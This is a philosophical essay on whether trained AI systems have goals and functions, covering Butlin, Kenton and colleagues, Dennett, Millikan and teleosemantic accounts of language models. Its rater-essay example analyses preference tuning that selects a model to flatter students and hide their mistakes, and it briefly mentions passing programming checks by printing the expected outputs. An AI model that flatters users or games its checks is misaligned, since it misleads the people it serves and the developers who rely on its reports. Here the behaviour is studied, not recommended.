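In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system chooses repeatedly among slot-machine levers and has to learn which pays best. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next. This is a little surprising, since a person who did the same thing would certainly be after the money. A good bandit program may also pull an unpromising lever to find out more about it, accepting a lower payout now for better choices later. That looks instrumental, although the pull changes the program's information and not the machines. Butlin could either accept such programs as exceptions or insist that the environment itself has to change.

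Planners are a harder case. A planner receives a complete model of its environment from a programmer and searches for the best course of action. Given the rules of the coin-and-key game, it would work out that the key leads to the chest and take the key for that reason. Butlin denies that it is an agent because it hasn't learned anything. He calls planning a crucial part of some kinds of reinforcement learning but thinks a system that only plans has little autonomy.

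On Butlin's account, DQN has a goal even though it moves without much reasoning, while a planner that compares the consequences of every move has none. The account is about goals that come from learning, so a goal the planner got from its designers would fall outside it.

Instinct raises a similar worry. Suppose a wasp digs a burrow, stocks it with paralysed prey and lays an egg there, without having learned to do any of this. Digging is useless unless the later steps follow, and natural selection favoured digging because of those steps. Selection was therefore sensitive to the instrumental value of digging, yet the wasp does not meet the learning condition. Butlin says his proposal still needs testing against biological cases, and the wasp example suggests that the learning condition needs more support than he gives it.

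Engineers often stop training a reinforcement learner once it plays well enough, and then use it with its weights fixed. Butlin prefers to say that the system is still an agent, because its moves still result from the right kind of process, although one could say that it was an agent only while it could learn. An untrained network that moves at random is not yet an agent, and it becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does. This view matches the selected-effects theory, on which a heart keeps the function that past selection gave it. It also implies, as Butlin accepts, that a chance duplicate of a person would not be an agent straight away.

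### The mimic

Suppose somebody records what a fully trained DQN does on every possible screen, then uses supervised learning to train a second network to give the same outputs. If the training succeeds perfectly, the two networks play identically. Butlin says that only the original DQN is an agent.

In the coin-and-key game, the second network's training data would pair the start of the game with the label "key" and the next room with the label "open the chest". The loss goes up if the network answers "coin" only because "coin" doesn't match the label. The 10 points never enter the calculation, and if the label had been "coin", training would have worked just as well. Butlin concedes that, in a sense, the network takes the key for its instrumental value, because that value explains why the recorded player took it. But the network's learning was insensitive to that value, so he treats talk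 of instrumental value as only a way of describing the training data.

This verdict is easy to accept if it concerns only what the mimic's history makes it supposed to do. Anyone who accepts that two identical hearts can differ in function should not be surprised that two identical players can differ in goals. But the difference in goals does not make the mimic safer. Petersen's point about the paperclip maximizer applies here too, because an exact mimic of a harmful player does the same harm. The difference in history would matter for predicting behavior only if the match were imperfect, or if somebody resumed each network's original training after moving the treasure.

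A better objection to the verdict comes from within historical theories. Suppose a developer copies DQN's weights onto another computer. The copy never learned anything there, but its moves still result from DQN's learning, so it would be odd for Butlin to deny that the copy is an agent. The mimic's moves also result from DQN's learning, by way of the recorded moves. If DQN had learned to take the coin, the mimic would have taken it too. On Millikan's definition, functions pass from one thing to another by copying, and her definition does not obviously require copying the weights.

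Butlin's verdict is therefore more convincing for a mimic trained on moves that a mathematician calculated to be best than for one trained on the moves of a real DQN. In the first case, no reinforcement learner ever took the key because of the chest, so there was no learned goal to pass on. In the second, the mimic belongs to a lineage in which later reward shaped earlier moves. Butlin treats the two cases alike, but a historical theory gives us good reason to distinguish them.

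### Would it have done something else?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent by this definition, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had changed.

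Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor, with a square to its left and another to its right. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that has had time to notice will start choosing left. If the ice instead gets so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time, it should choose left in order to slide right.

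The method can also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. The mouse will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

A thermostat would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. It would keep turning the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most reinforcement learners. A frozen policy doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

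Their definition can be applied to Butlin's cases too. The results differ from his in almost every row:

| System | An agent for Butlin? | An agent by itself, on Kenton and colleagues' definition? | An agent together with its creation process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| AlexNet with fixed weights | No | No | Yes |
| DQN with fixed weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mimic with fixed weights | No | No | Yes, but what it is after depends on what the process includes |
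| Planner | No | Yes, if it receives an updated model | Yes |

AlexNet is in the last column because a different scoring rule would have led its training to produce different answers. Kenton and colleagues treat a similar case the same way. In some reinforcement learners, one component, the actor, chooses actions guided by another, the critic, which predicts the reward. They count the critic as a separate agent whose aim is to predict accurately. So even with the creation process included, their definition doesn't make Butlin's distinction between predicting well and acting to bring something about.

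For the mimic, it matters where the creation process begins, which the definition doesn't specify. If the process consists only of training on a fixed list of labels, moving the treasure has no effect, and the process adapts only to changes in how the labels are scored. If it includes DQN's training, moving the treasure changes the recorded moves and therefore the mimic.

Kenton and colleagues consider a system's origins, but their theory isn't a selected-effects theory, because it depends on what a system or its creators *would* do if the world changed rather than on what happened in the past. On their account, a chance duplicate of a person would count as an agent at once, because he could adapt without help from a creation process. History matters mainly for systems that can no longer adapt.

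Petersen gives a reason to think that such systems' goals belong to the training process. Learning requires a measure of error, and an error is a distance from some state the system is supposed to reach. A chess program may learn to protect its queen, but its errors are measured against winning games, a standard that stays fixed while it learns. For DQN, that standard is the game score. Once training ends, the program that used the score to correct the network is gone, although the learned behavior remains.

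Other formal definitions leave out a system's origins. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem where the agent can't see everything that matters. How the machine was made doesn't matter. One result is that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation. This seems a serious drawback of ignoring history.

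### Does the modeller choose the agent?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes, which they call frame-dependence. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, a researcher using their method will conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake. Abel (2025) goes further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that the properties other theorists have proposed as essential to agency all depend on a frame, so any basic science of agency has to allow for this.

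The mouse example poses little difficulty. Whether the mouse changes direction when somebody moves the cheese doesn't depend on any model, and a researcher who adds the cheese will discover that the smaller model was misleading. The actor and the critic are a harder case. They are two agents with different aims in a detailed model and a single agent that tries to get reward in a coarser one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. The number of agents then depends on how much detail the researcher wants, even though experiments can test what each model implies.

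Butlin's account has a version of this problem too, because it depends on what counts as one output. For DQN, one output is obviously a single move, but what counts is less clear for a language model.

### Language models

In 2022, Butlin judged that foundation models such as GPT-3 were not agents. A foundation model is a large network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in huge quantities of text. During training, a program compares the model's guess with the real next word, and the text that follows is the same whatever the model guessed. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would now be useful. But the model had no chance to learn to plan for the sake of later words, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. Even if it learned to consider how a sentence might continue in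 order to guess the next word better, Butlin would not count that as agency.

Developers also use reinforcement learning after this stage. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how they train a second model to stand in for human judges, then use its scores to reward the language model's responses. The paper presents writing as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and receives rewards.

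If each word is an output, this training seems to meet Butlin's conditions. Earlier words become inputs for later ones, and a high score for the whole response can strengthen an opening whose benefit comes only several sentences later. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, which also credits early moves with the total that follows. But one could also treat the whole response as a single output. The model then receives a prompt, gives one answer, gets a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt, much as a bandit program pulls a lever. Butlin takes this second view of translation systems that compare whole sentences before choosing one. Whether a training run produces an agent could therefore depend on how one describes the outputs, and a historical theory was supposed to avoid that kind of observer-relativity.

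Current language models are a clearer case, because they are also trained by reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and is rewarded only if the program works at the end. Running the program first repairs nothing, but it produces an error message that shows where the fault is. The computer generates this message, not the model, and the message depends on what the model chose to do. If training strengthens the habit of running the program first because it leads to more successful repairs, the habit is like taking the key. Both of Butlin's conditions then hold, however we divide the outputs within each step. On his account, such a model has goals and keeps them when its developers freeze the weights.

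A language model with fixed weights may also be an agent by itself under Kenton and colleagues' account. They point out that it's easy to tell people that their actions now have different consequences. If someone tells a capable language model that the command for listing files now deletes them, the model will usually stop using it to list files. Neither a thermostat nor DQN can do this.

Some of what such a model does may still not be in pursuit of a goal. For example, it may have learned to run faulty programs to find the error by predicting text written by programmers who did the same. Reinforcement learning might then have strengthened the habit or barely changed it. Butlin allows for this, since he thinks that some of an agent's outputs are not actions and that systems become agents by degrees. But to say whether a particular habit serves a goal, we would have to know how much each kind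 of training contributed to it.

Developers sometimes create a real mimic by training one language model, through supervised learning, on transcripts that another model produced after reinforcement learning. By Butlin's account, the original model has goals, but the mimic does not if it has had no reinforcement learning of its own, even if it repairs programs in almost the same way. But if the transcripts pass on goals as well as habits, the mimic has goals too.

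## Do the designers bring the observer back in?

Developers choose a network's loss or reward, collect its training data and decide when to stop training, all with some purpose in mind. A critic could therefore say that a trained system's functions are only its makers' purposes. A hammer is for driving nails because people want nails driven, not because the steel has a purpose of its own. On this view, gradient descent is a more complicated way of making the same kind of thing. Searle counts makers among the people on whom assigned functions depend, so functions based on training history would still depend on an observer.

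### Original and derived functions

A derived function, like that of the chameleon's new pattern, comes from the purposes or functions of whatever produced the item. An original function doesn't come from anything else's purposes or functions. A hammer's function is usually thought to be derived. On the selected-effects theory, a heart's function is original, because hearts had no maker.

In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Steve asks whether a hammer gains a function if somebody starts using it only as a doorstop, and whether it is still for pounding nails. He thinks most philosophers would say that there is no deep fact here and that the answer depends on our intentions, but wouldn't say this about hearts or eyes.

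Under Millikan's definition, a tool can get its function in two ways. Suppose somebody invents a device for coring pineapples. It isn't a copy of anything, so it can't have inherited a function. But its inventor intended to core pineapples, and Millikan holds that an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended. The intention led to the device as a means of doing this, so the device has the derived function of coring pineapples. If factories copy it because it cores pineapples well, the copies also have this function in their own right.

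*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes one step of this account. It accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them plausibly have functions of Millikan's kind, but denies that intentions are purposeful *only* because of those functions. On either view, the pineapple corer has a derived function because somebody made it for a purpose.

The inventor's purpose is also part of the device's history, and no later description can change it. So even if a trained network's functions were only its makers' purposes, they wouldn't have to depend on how anyone describes the network now. They would depend on present attitudes only if the purposes of today's users also counted.

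### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that the designers' intentions do count. His example is a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A US quarter puts the detector into a state he calls Q. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q, and we call this a mistake, even though the detector responds to them just as it does to quarters. Dennett says that only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

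Now suppose somebody installs the detector in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design from a US quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so either coin still puts the detector into the same physical state. Accepting a quarter-balboa would be a mistake in the United States, but in Panama the mistake is accepting a US quarter, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

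Dennett thinks people are no different. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show the tribe acetylene, another hydrocarbon gas, and the tribe calls it glug. Nothing in the tribe's past behaviour or present dispositions settles whether "glug" meant methane or any hydrocarbon gas, so nothing settles whether the tribe has made a mistake.

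An engineer's plans might settle what a machine is for, but natural selection has no plans that could settle what our thoughts are about. When we try to read Mother Nature's mind, Dennett says, "there is no text to be interpreted". He holds that if two accounts of what something is for are both well supported, there is no fact about which is right.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, explains that Dennett was answering people who think computers can't think because the meaning of their states comes from their programmers. Most replies try to show that computers can have meaning of their own. Dennett replies instead that the meaning of our thoughts is derived too, from natural selection, whose intentionality he calls "just as real" as ours. He is not saying that human purposes are unreal.

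The detector's history settles more about its function than Dennett's example suggests. A machine that accepts slugs loses money, and Dennett expects owners to install better detectors if slugs become common. If owners scrapped one model because it lost money this way and kept another that didn't, they selected for accepting quarters and not slugs, however anyone describes it.

Balboas are a harder case. If none ever reached an American machine, we can't tell from the owners' choices whether they kept the model for accepting US quarters or for accepting coins of that size and weight. The frog's history left the same kind of gap, because its ancestors never met any bees. The designers' intention seems to settle the question where selection can't. They meant the detector to accept US quarters, and a balboa isn't one, even if they had never heard of balboas. Dennett could answer that this only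 moves the problem to the designers' thoughts, because the meaning of their word "quarter" may be no more definite than that of "glug".

The new owners of the detector in Panama may be using it for something other than its function, as people use coins to turn screws. But suppose they order a thousand more because the first one accepted balboas. The new detectors exist partly because an earlier one accepted balboas, so accepting balboas is one of their functions. People's purposes led to this function by adding to the detectors' history, and describing the first detector differently would not have been enough.

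### Does selection need intentions?

Dennett argues that because natural selection has no plans, no deeper facts settle what our states are for. Millikan rejects this inference in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. She thinks the absence of plans in nature removes one source of indeterminacy.

Changing our minds about what a person believes on one matter can force us to reinterpret their other beliefs, and several quite different sets of beliefs may fit everything the person does. Some philosophers conclude that what people mean is indeterminate throughout. But natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so uncertainty about what one organ is for can't spread to the others in this way.

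Millikan accepts that some local cases have no clear answer. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. A sense organ might likewise have evolved under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information for two purposes, which would make its signals ambiguous.

This blocks the conclusion that our purposes are open to interpretation everywhere, though it doesn't refute the glug example, which is local. Sober's reply to Fodor supports her, because it shows how one effect rather than another can cause reproduction without anybody intending it.

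Nanay has a different objection to comparing selection with design. If somebody designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that particular corkscrew has that function. But selection acted on the hearts of a patient's ancestors, not on the patient's own heart. For the patient's heart to have the same function as theirs, it has to belong to the same type. Descent alone doesn't pick out the right type, as the penguin's flipper showed. Nanay thinks that dividing a lineage by its selection pressures assumes the function we wanted to explain.

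But we can state which pressures acted on the ancestors without first saying what the patient's heart is for, so the definition doesn't have to be circular. This problem hardly arises for trained networks, because the network people use is normally the one that training shaped, or an exact copy of it.

### Where the borrowing stops

Abram Demski describes a chain in which evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised a language model. He worries that a historical theory makes all of their purposes derived from earlier ones, and so needs some original source to avoid an infinite regress. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, so Demski was baffled to find a book on teleosemantics that credits human beings with original meaning too.

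The regress arises only if a function is derived whenever something with a purpose produced it. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapse in the rat's brain gets its function from what it did during the rat's lifetime, regardless of what the brain's learning mechanism is for. Likewise, if training is the right kind of history, a feature of a network can have an original function even though developers set up the training.

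The feature may also have a derived function, because the developers gave the training procedure a purpose. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effects theory needs derived functions, and that they can cover what selection produces within a single lifetime. A network's feature could have one function from its training and another from the developers' purposes, and usually the two functions would agree.

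Demski doubts that the contrast between original and derived purpose matters much. He grants that people have goals in a different way than hammers have purposes, but he doesn't think the difference is that a hammer's purpose is derived. He adds that there is no regress to stop if purpose depends on present structure instead of history. Simple optimising processes can arise by chance and produce more powerful ones, so purpose can appear gradually. He is right that a derived function need not be a lesser one. A smoke alarm's function is derived, but people can still die when it fails. The contrast does matter, though, when a system's makers wanted one thing and its training favoured another.

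### Can anything artificial learn?

Fred Dretske thought that agency requires learning. According to Butlin, Dretske (1993) argued in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning.

Butlin finds this odd, because Dretske's own earlier book mentions learning in connectionist systems, as people then called neural networks. AlexNet, the image classifier, seems to be a clear counterexample. People designed it to change in response to feedback, but the feedback, rather than any engineer, determined how it changed, including which pattern of activity would go with pandas.

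Dretske's claim is more plausible for a machine whose makers install every state by hand. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a published reply, questions the claim even in this case. A machine can acquire a state that already represents something, or have a state that only later comes to represent something. Makers could therefore install states that don't represent anything yet but predictably will.

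AlexNet also shows what is wrong with comparing a trained network to a hammer. Millikan points out that a clothes dryer's circuit diagram describes how the designers meant the dryer to work, not how a particular dryer actually works, which is why the diagram helps with repairs. AlexNet's designers could draw a diagram of its layers, but not one showing the job of each weight, because they never assigned those jobs. If features inside the network have functions, most of those functions can't have come from a designer's plan for that feature.

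### Breeders and raters

Suppose shepherds spend many generations breeding from the dogs that round up sheep best. The shepherds' minds are among the causes of the dogs' herding behaviour, but it is also a fact about the past that some dogs left more puppies because they herded well. That fact will not change if everyone later comes to think of the breed as ornamental.

Breeders can change a trait's function, but only by breeding. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, gives the example of the Basset Hound's long ears. Hunters bred the dogs to track small game, and the ears helped trap and hold scent. Few Americans hunt with Bassets now, but breeders keep the ears long because they look cute, even though such ears are prone to infection. Eaton concludes that the ears' function has changed. It changed because breeders started choosing dogs for a different reason, not merely because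 people called the ears cute.

Minds do some of the selecting in nature too. If peacocks have large tails because peahens preferred them, the function of the tails is to attract peahens. That function depends on peahens' past preferences, not on how anyone describes the tails today.

Eaton thinks that tools get their functions in much the same way as Bassets, through people choosing which versions to make more of. She rejects the view that makers' intentions supply the functions, because she thinks it would take something like magic to put a goal into an inanimate object. Her argument doesn't rule out that having a function is a relation, like being owned. A house can belong to somebody without anything passing from the owner into the bricks.

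Her example of the phonograph is more persuasive. Edison invented it in 1877 and intended it for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. Reproducing music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted that use when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. But people wanted music, and manufacturers kept the changes that made phonographs better at playing it. Eaton concludes that playing music became the phonograph's function, whatever Edison intended.

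Like the shepherds, human raters who score a language model's answers are part of the environment that does the selecting. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which developers made by training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning to give answers that people judged better. A rater's judgement is an observer's opinion, but once it has become a score and changed the weights, it is part of the model's past, just as a tsetse fly's bite is part of a zebra's. If the rater later decides that the answer was bad, this won't change which answers training strengthened.

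### When the raters reward something else

Suppose that developers want a model to help students improve their essays, and ask raters to score its answers for helpfulness. Each essay contains a serious mistake. The raters are students too, and they like praise. On average, praising the essay raises an answer's score by 3 points out of 10, and pointing out the mistake lowers it by 1. If the model praises essays with probability *a* and points out the mistake with probability *b*, its average score is

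5 + 3*a* − *b*.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise this number, so it pushes *a* up and *b* down. A model that always praises and never mentions the mistake averages 8 points, while the blunt, useful model the developers had in mind averages 4. The developers' wish for helpfulness isn't in the formula, so it could have affected the training only by changing the scores, for instance if the raters had followed their instructions better.

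The designers' intention and the history of selection now give different standards of success:

| | By the designers' intention | By the history of selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the model's way of answering is for | Helping students | Flattering students |
| It praises the essay and leaves out the mistake | Failure | Success |
| It points out the mistake without any praise | Success | Failure |

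The model flatters because flattering answers scored well, so the flattery isn't a random fault like a crack in a hammer's handle. The critic who compared the network to a hammer has to say that the flattery isn't for anything, since nobody wanted it, and this leaves out why the model flatters. The selected-effects theory explains how the flattery differs from a random fault, provided that training is the right kind of history.

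The designers' intention still matters, however. On Millikan's account, the training procedure can have the function of producing helpful models, and each model it produces then has the derived function of being helpful. She adds that a thing may be unable to perform its derived function because whatever produced it wasn't working under its normal conditions. Training with raters who ignore their instructions is an example. The model as a whole would then be a defective helper, while its habit of flattering would be doing what training selected it to do. Garson already allows an antibody to have two conflicting functions, and no observer has to decide which of them is real.

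One could object that the developers did design the model to flatter, without realising it, because they set out to get high scores and flattery gets high scores. Millikan discusses a similar question about a chess computer that tends to bring its queen out early, although its program contains no such instruction. She thinks it matters whether this tendency follows logically from the design or is merely caused by it. Our digestive systems, for example, are designed to digest chocolate mousse, even though selection never favoured digesting mousse in particular.

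Flattery is hard to place on either side of her line. If the system was designed to get high scores, flattering answers might be like mousse, another thing of the kind it was designed to handle. But the developers wanted high scores only as a sign of helpfulness, and flattery doesn't follow from helpfulness. Since they intended both high scores as the means and helpfulness as the end, their intention may not give a single answer either.

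The scores are much better evidence of what the model will do with the next essay than the developers' aims are, because the aims shaped the weights only through the scores and other training choices. If the developers discover the flattery, they can correctly call it a malfunction by the standard of what they intended. But to give the model's way of answering a different selected function, they would have to change the scores and train it again.

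## What was a language model selected to do?

The essay tutor learned to flatter from a single kind of score, but a current language model usually goes through several kinds of training. Developers first train it to predict text, then to give answers people prefer and to complete tasks whose results a computer can check. If training can give functions to parts of a network, each kind of training may give different ones.

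### What each kind of training keeps

In pre-training, the stage of learning to predict text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual next word. A word given a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the loss, and one given 80% adds only 0.22. Pre-training therefore keeps weights because they made the actual next word more probable.

This is different from making true statements more probable. Suppose 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. A network that matches these proportions has an average loss of

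−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

A network that assigns a probability of 99% to Canberra, the right answer, and 1% to Sydney has an average loss of about 1.39, so gradient descent would move its probability for Canberra back towards 70%. The network can get a lower loss than 70% gives only by distinguishing between kinds of author, since Canberra is more likely to appear in an encyclopedia than in a quiz contestant's answer.

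Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers its raters liked. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish estimating how often different texts occur from predicting a good response, and argue that these aims often conflict. Suppose 30% of the texts that name Australia's capital say it is Sydney. A model that estimates text frequencies well will give "Sydney" a probability of 30%, but a model that answers "Sydney" that often is an unreliable source. Preference tuning will favour answering "Canberra" every time if the raters know the capital, but "Sydney" if they all think that is the capital.

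When a task has a checkable result, the reward doesn't depend on anyone liking the answer. A model asked to multiply 347 by 28 is rewarded only if its final answer is 9,716. For a programming task, the check may be a set of tests that the program has to pass. Passing the check is then the effect that explains why the weights lasted, and it usually requires solving the problem. But a program that just prints the expected outputs would also pass.

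### Is any of this about the world?

The frog's detector helped the frog's ancestors catch something in their environment. Predicting the next word is less obviously connected to what the words are about. Butlin doubted this connection in 2021 but has since changed his position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that states inside a language model can be about things in the world, whether or not a person interprets them that way. For a state to be about a thing, they require that it carry information about the thing and that training selected it for carrying that information. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet. Most people know about enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, and a language model can get information about it in the same way.

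For the second requirement, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it is supposed to achieve by predicting words, such as describing something accurately or solving a practical problem. Success at the ultimate functions can depend on facts outside the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière find the clearest case in preference tuning, because developers often tell raters to reward factual accuracy. If a state inside the network lasted because the information it carried led to true answers, it has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents the world when it leads to a false answer. The state can have this function even if the model is unreliable, just as a mating display can have the function of attracting mates even if it usually fails.

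Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure added after pre-training, could be what makes a model's states about the world. Pre-training is what makes language models impressive. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on many language tasks without any fine-tuning of its own.

But an ability and its function can have different sources. A sniffer dog's sense of smell evolved over millions of years and its training may have taken only a few months, yet only the training explains why the dog sits when it smells explosives. If training can give functions at all, a short period of it can give the dog's sitting the function of reporting explosives. Fine-tuning has also become less marginal since Grindrod wrote, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a later blog post that it is increasingly central to what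 the models can do.

Grindrod's objection to pre-training is that a network trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing would probably also become good at predicting the next word. So good prediction doesn't show that a network has any function to do with the world.

This is right, but a selected-effects theorist asks what actually helped during training, not what would have been enough in some other case. Frogs could have evolved in a pond full of nutritious pellets, but that doesn't show that their detectors have nothing to do with flies. For language models, the theorist asks whether keeping track of the world helped actual networks predict their training text.

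Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training sometimes selected language models to represent the world, because people can describe one state of the world in many ways. Learning the state once requires storing less than memorising the descriptions. For example, a network that memorised the distance between each pair of 100 cities would need to store 4,950 distances. It could calculate all of them from 200 numbers, the latitude and longitude of each city.

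The main example in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A separate classifier, given only the network's activations, identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations as if a square had changed colour, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. So the network was using information about the board to make its predictions.

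Goldstein and Levinstein count training as the selection process that teleosemantic theories require for representing the world, and conclude that language models meet this condition. In effect, lowering the loss plays the role in training that leaving more offspring plays in evolution. If tracking a game board lowered a network's loss, the states that track the board have the function of doing so.

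Even if that is true, it isn't clear that the board is outside the text. The position of the pieces follows from the list of moves and the rules, so a computer could generate the whole training set without anyone placing a piece on a board, and training on it would produce the same network. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves remark that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" that makes some moves grammatical. Othello-GPT still shows that pre-training can favour states that track something the text never mentions, which is more than counting which words go together.

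Cities are better evidence, because their positions don't follow from any rules of language. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the approximate locations of real places from the activations of the language model Llama 2. This doesn't by itself show that the model uses this information. If every text in its training data had put Lisbon in Norway, a network that also put it there would have had a lower loss than one that put it in Portugal. Pre-training favoured Lisbon's true position only because the people who wrote the actual training texts mostly knew where Lisbon was.

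### Truth or what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, treats this dependence on people as an objection. It argues that states of a pre-trained network represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning makes them represent what people believe instead. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises a similar worry that nothing guarantees the model stays connected to the world, because people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings.

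Suppose raters score answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 10 of them. A model that always says what the raters believe will please them on all 100 questions, while one that always tells the truth will please them on only 90, because they will give its true answers to the other 10 lower scores.

One could reply that the facts led to the raters' correct beliefs about the other 90 questions, and those beliefs led to the scores. On this view, selection favoured the model's answers for fitting into this whole sequence, as it did with the frog's detector.

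A frog got no benefit from catching a pellet, so its detector helped only when food was there, whereas a model that repeats its raters' mistake still gets the full reward. This seems to me a good reason to describe much preference tuning as selection for agreeing with raters. Such tuning favours accuracy as far as the raters can recognise it, which may be quite far if they look the answers up.

Checkable tasks leave less room for this problem. A wrong answer to a multiplication question gets no reward even if everyone believes it, unless the answer key contains the same mistake. Training on such tasks therefore favours correct arithmetic over agreement with people. But a computer cannot check most claims about uranium or Lisbon this way, so these functions may be limited to subjects such as mathematics and programming.

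Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire functions while people are using it. If a prompt gives a few colour words with their numerical codes, a large model can often work out the codes for other colours, although its weights don't change. They count this as learning, partly because some research suggests that the network carries out something like gradient descent as it reads the prompt. Any function the model gained this way would disappear when the conversation ended. On Garson's theory, it probably wouldn't gain one at all, because it needn't have tried and dropped any other way of answering.

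### Parts that no longer do anything

A network can also contain parts that earlier training favoured but that are now useless. Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* warns against explaining a structure by looking only at the finished network. A neuron that responds to a neat category could be vestigial, like a human tailbone, or a side effect of training that was never useful, so its response alone doesn't show that the network relies on it. A structure may also exist only because an earlier one made it possible, as complex eyes needed simple light sensors first.

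Saphra thinks vestiges are likely because networks change so much during training. Early on, a language model behaves much like a table of which words tend to follow which, and it picks up wider linguistic patterns later. Something that helped the model predict in the early way may remain after it has stopped predicting that way.

For example, suppose a feature receives an input *x* through a weight *u* and affects the output through a weight *v*, so that it contributes *v* × *u* × *x*. Early in training, *u* is 2 and *v* is 1. Then a better feature replaces it and *v* falls to zero. The slope of the loss with respect to *u* is proportional to *v*, so it is now zero too, and *u* stays at 2. The feature still responds to *x* as it did before, so a researcher who looks for it will find it, but it no longer affects the output.

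Weight decay would slowly remove this feature. If every step shrinks the weights by 0.1%, *u* halves about every 700 steps. Griffiths suggested that a trait's relevant history goes back long enough for a useless trait to degenerate noticeably, and the decay rate lets us calculate that period. Without weight decay, the useless feature never degenerates, so his suggestion sets no limit on how far back the relevant history goes.

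The same test matters for features that pre-training built and preference tuning did not change. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that preference tuning includes a constraint that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. A feature might therefore survive tuning without helping the model earn any ratings. Its survival is weak evidence that it has a new function, and what it did in pre-training may still best explain why it is there.

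Researchers can sometimes watch a network replace one method with another during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorised the training examples. With more training, it learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. Both methods give the right answers to the training examples, so researchers can't tell from those answers alone which method the network is using, or whether remnants of the old one are still there.

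Saphra's own example comes from training text classifiers many times from different random starting points. The finished classifiers fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. Saphra and colleagues suspected that each cluster occupied its own basin, a low region of the loss from which training doesn't escape. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The finished classifiers alone couldn't rule this out, so the team also checked copies saved at several points during training. They found that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it over time.

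Copies of a model saved during training show when a structure appeared, but not why it lasted. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions. To test whether a feature was selected for some effect, researchers could go back to a saved copy, block only that effect, and check whether the loss rises and whether the feature still persists with further training.

### Choosing a character

Predicting what an angry customer or a careful doctor will write next is easier with some model of that person. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that pre-training teaches a network to simulate a huge range of such characters, both real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say that others had the idea before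 them.

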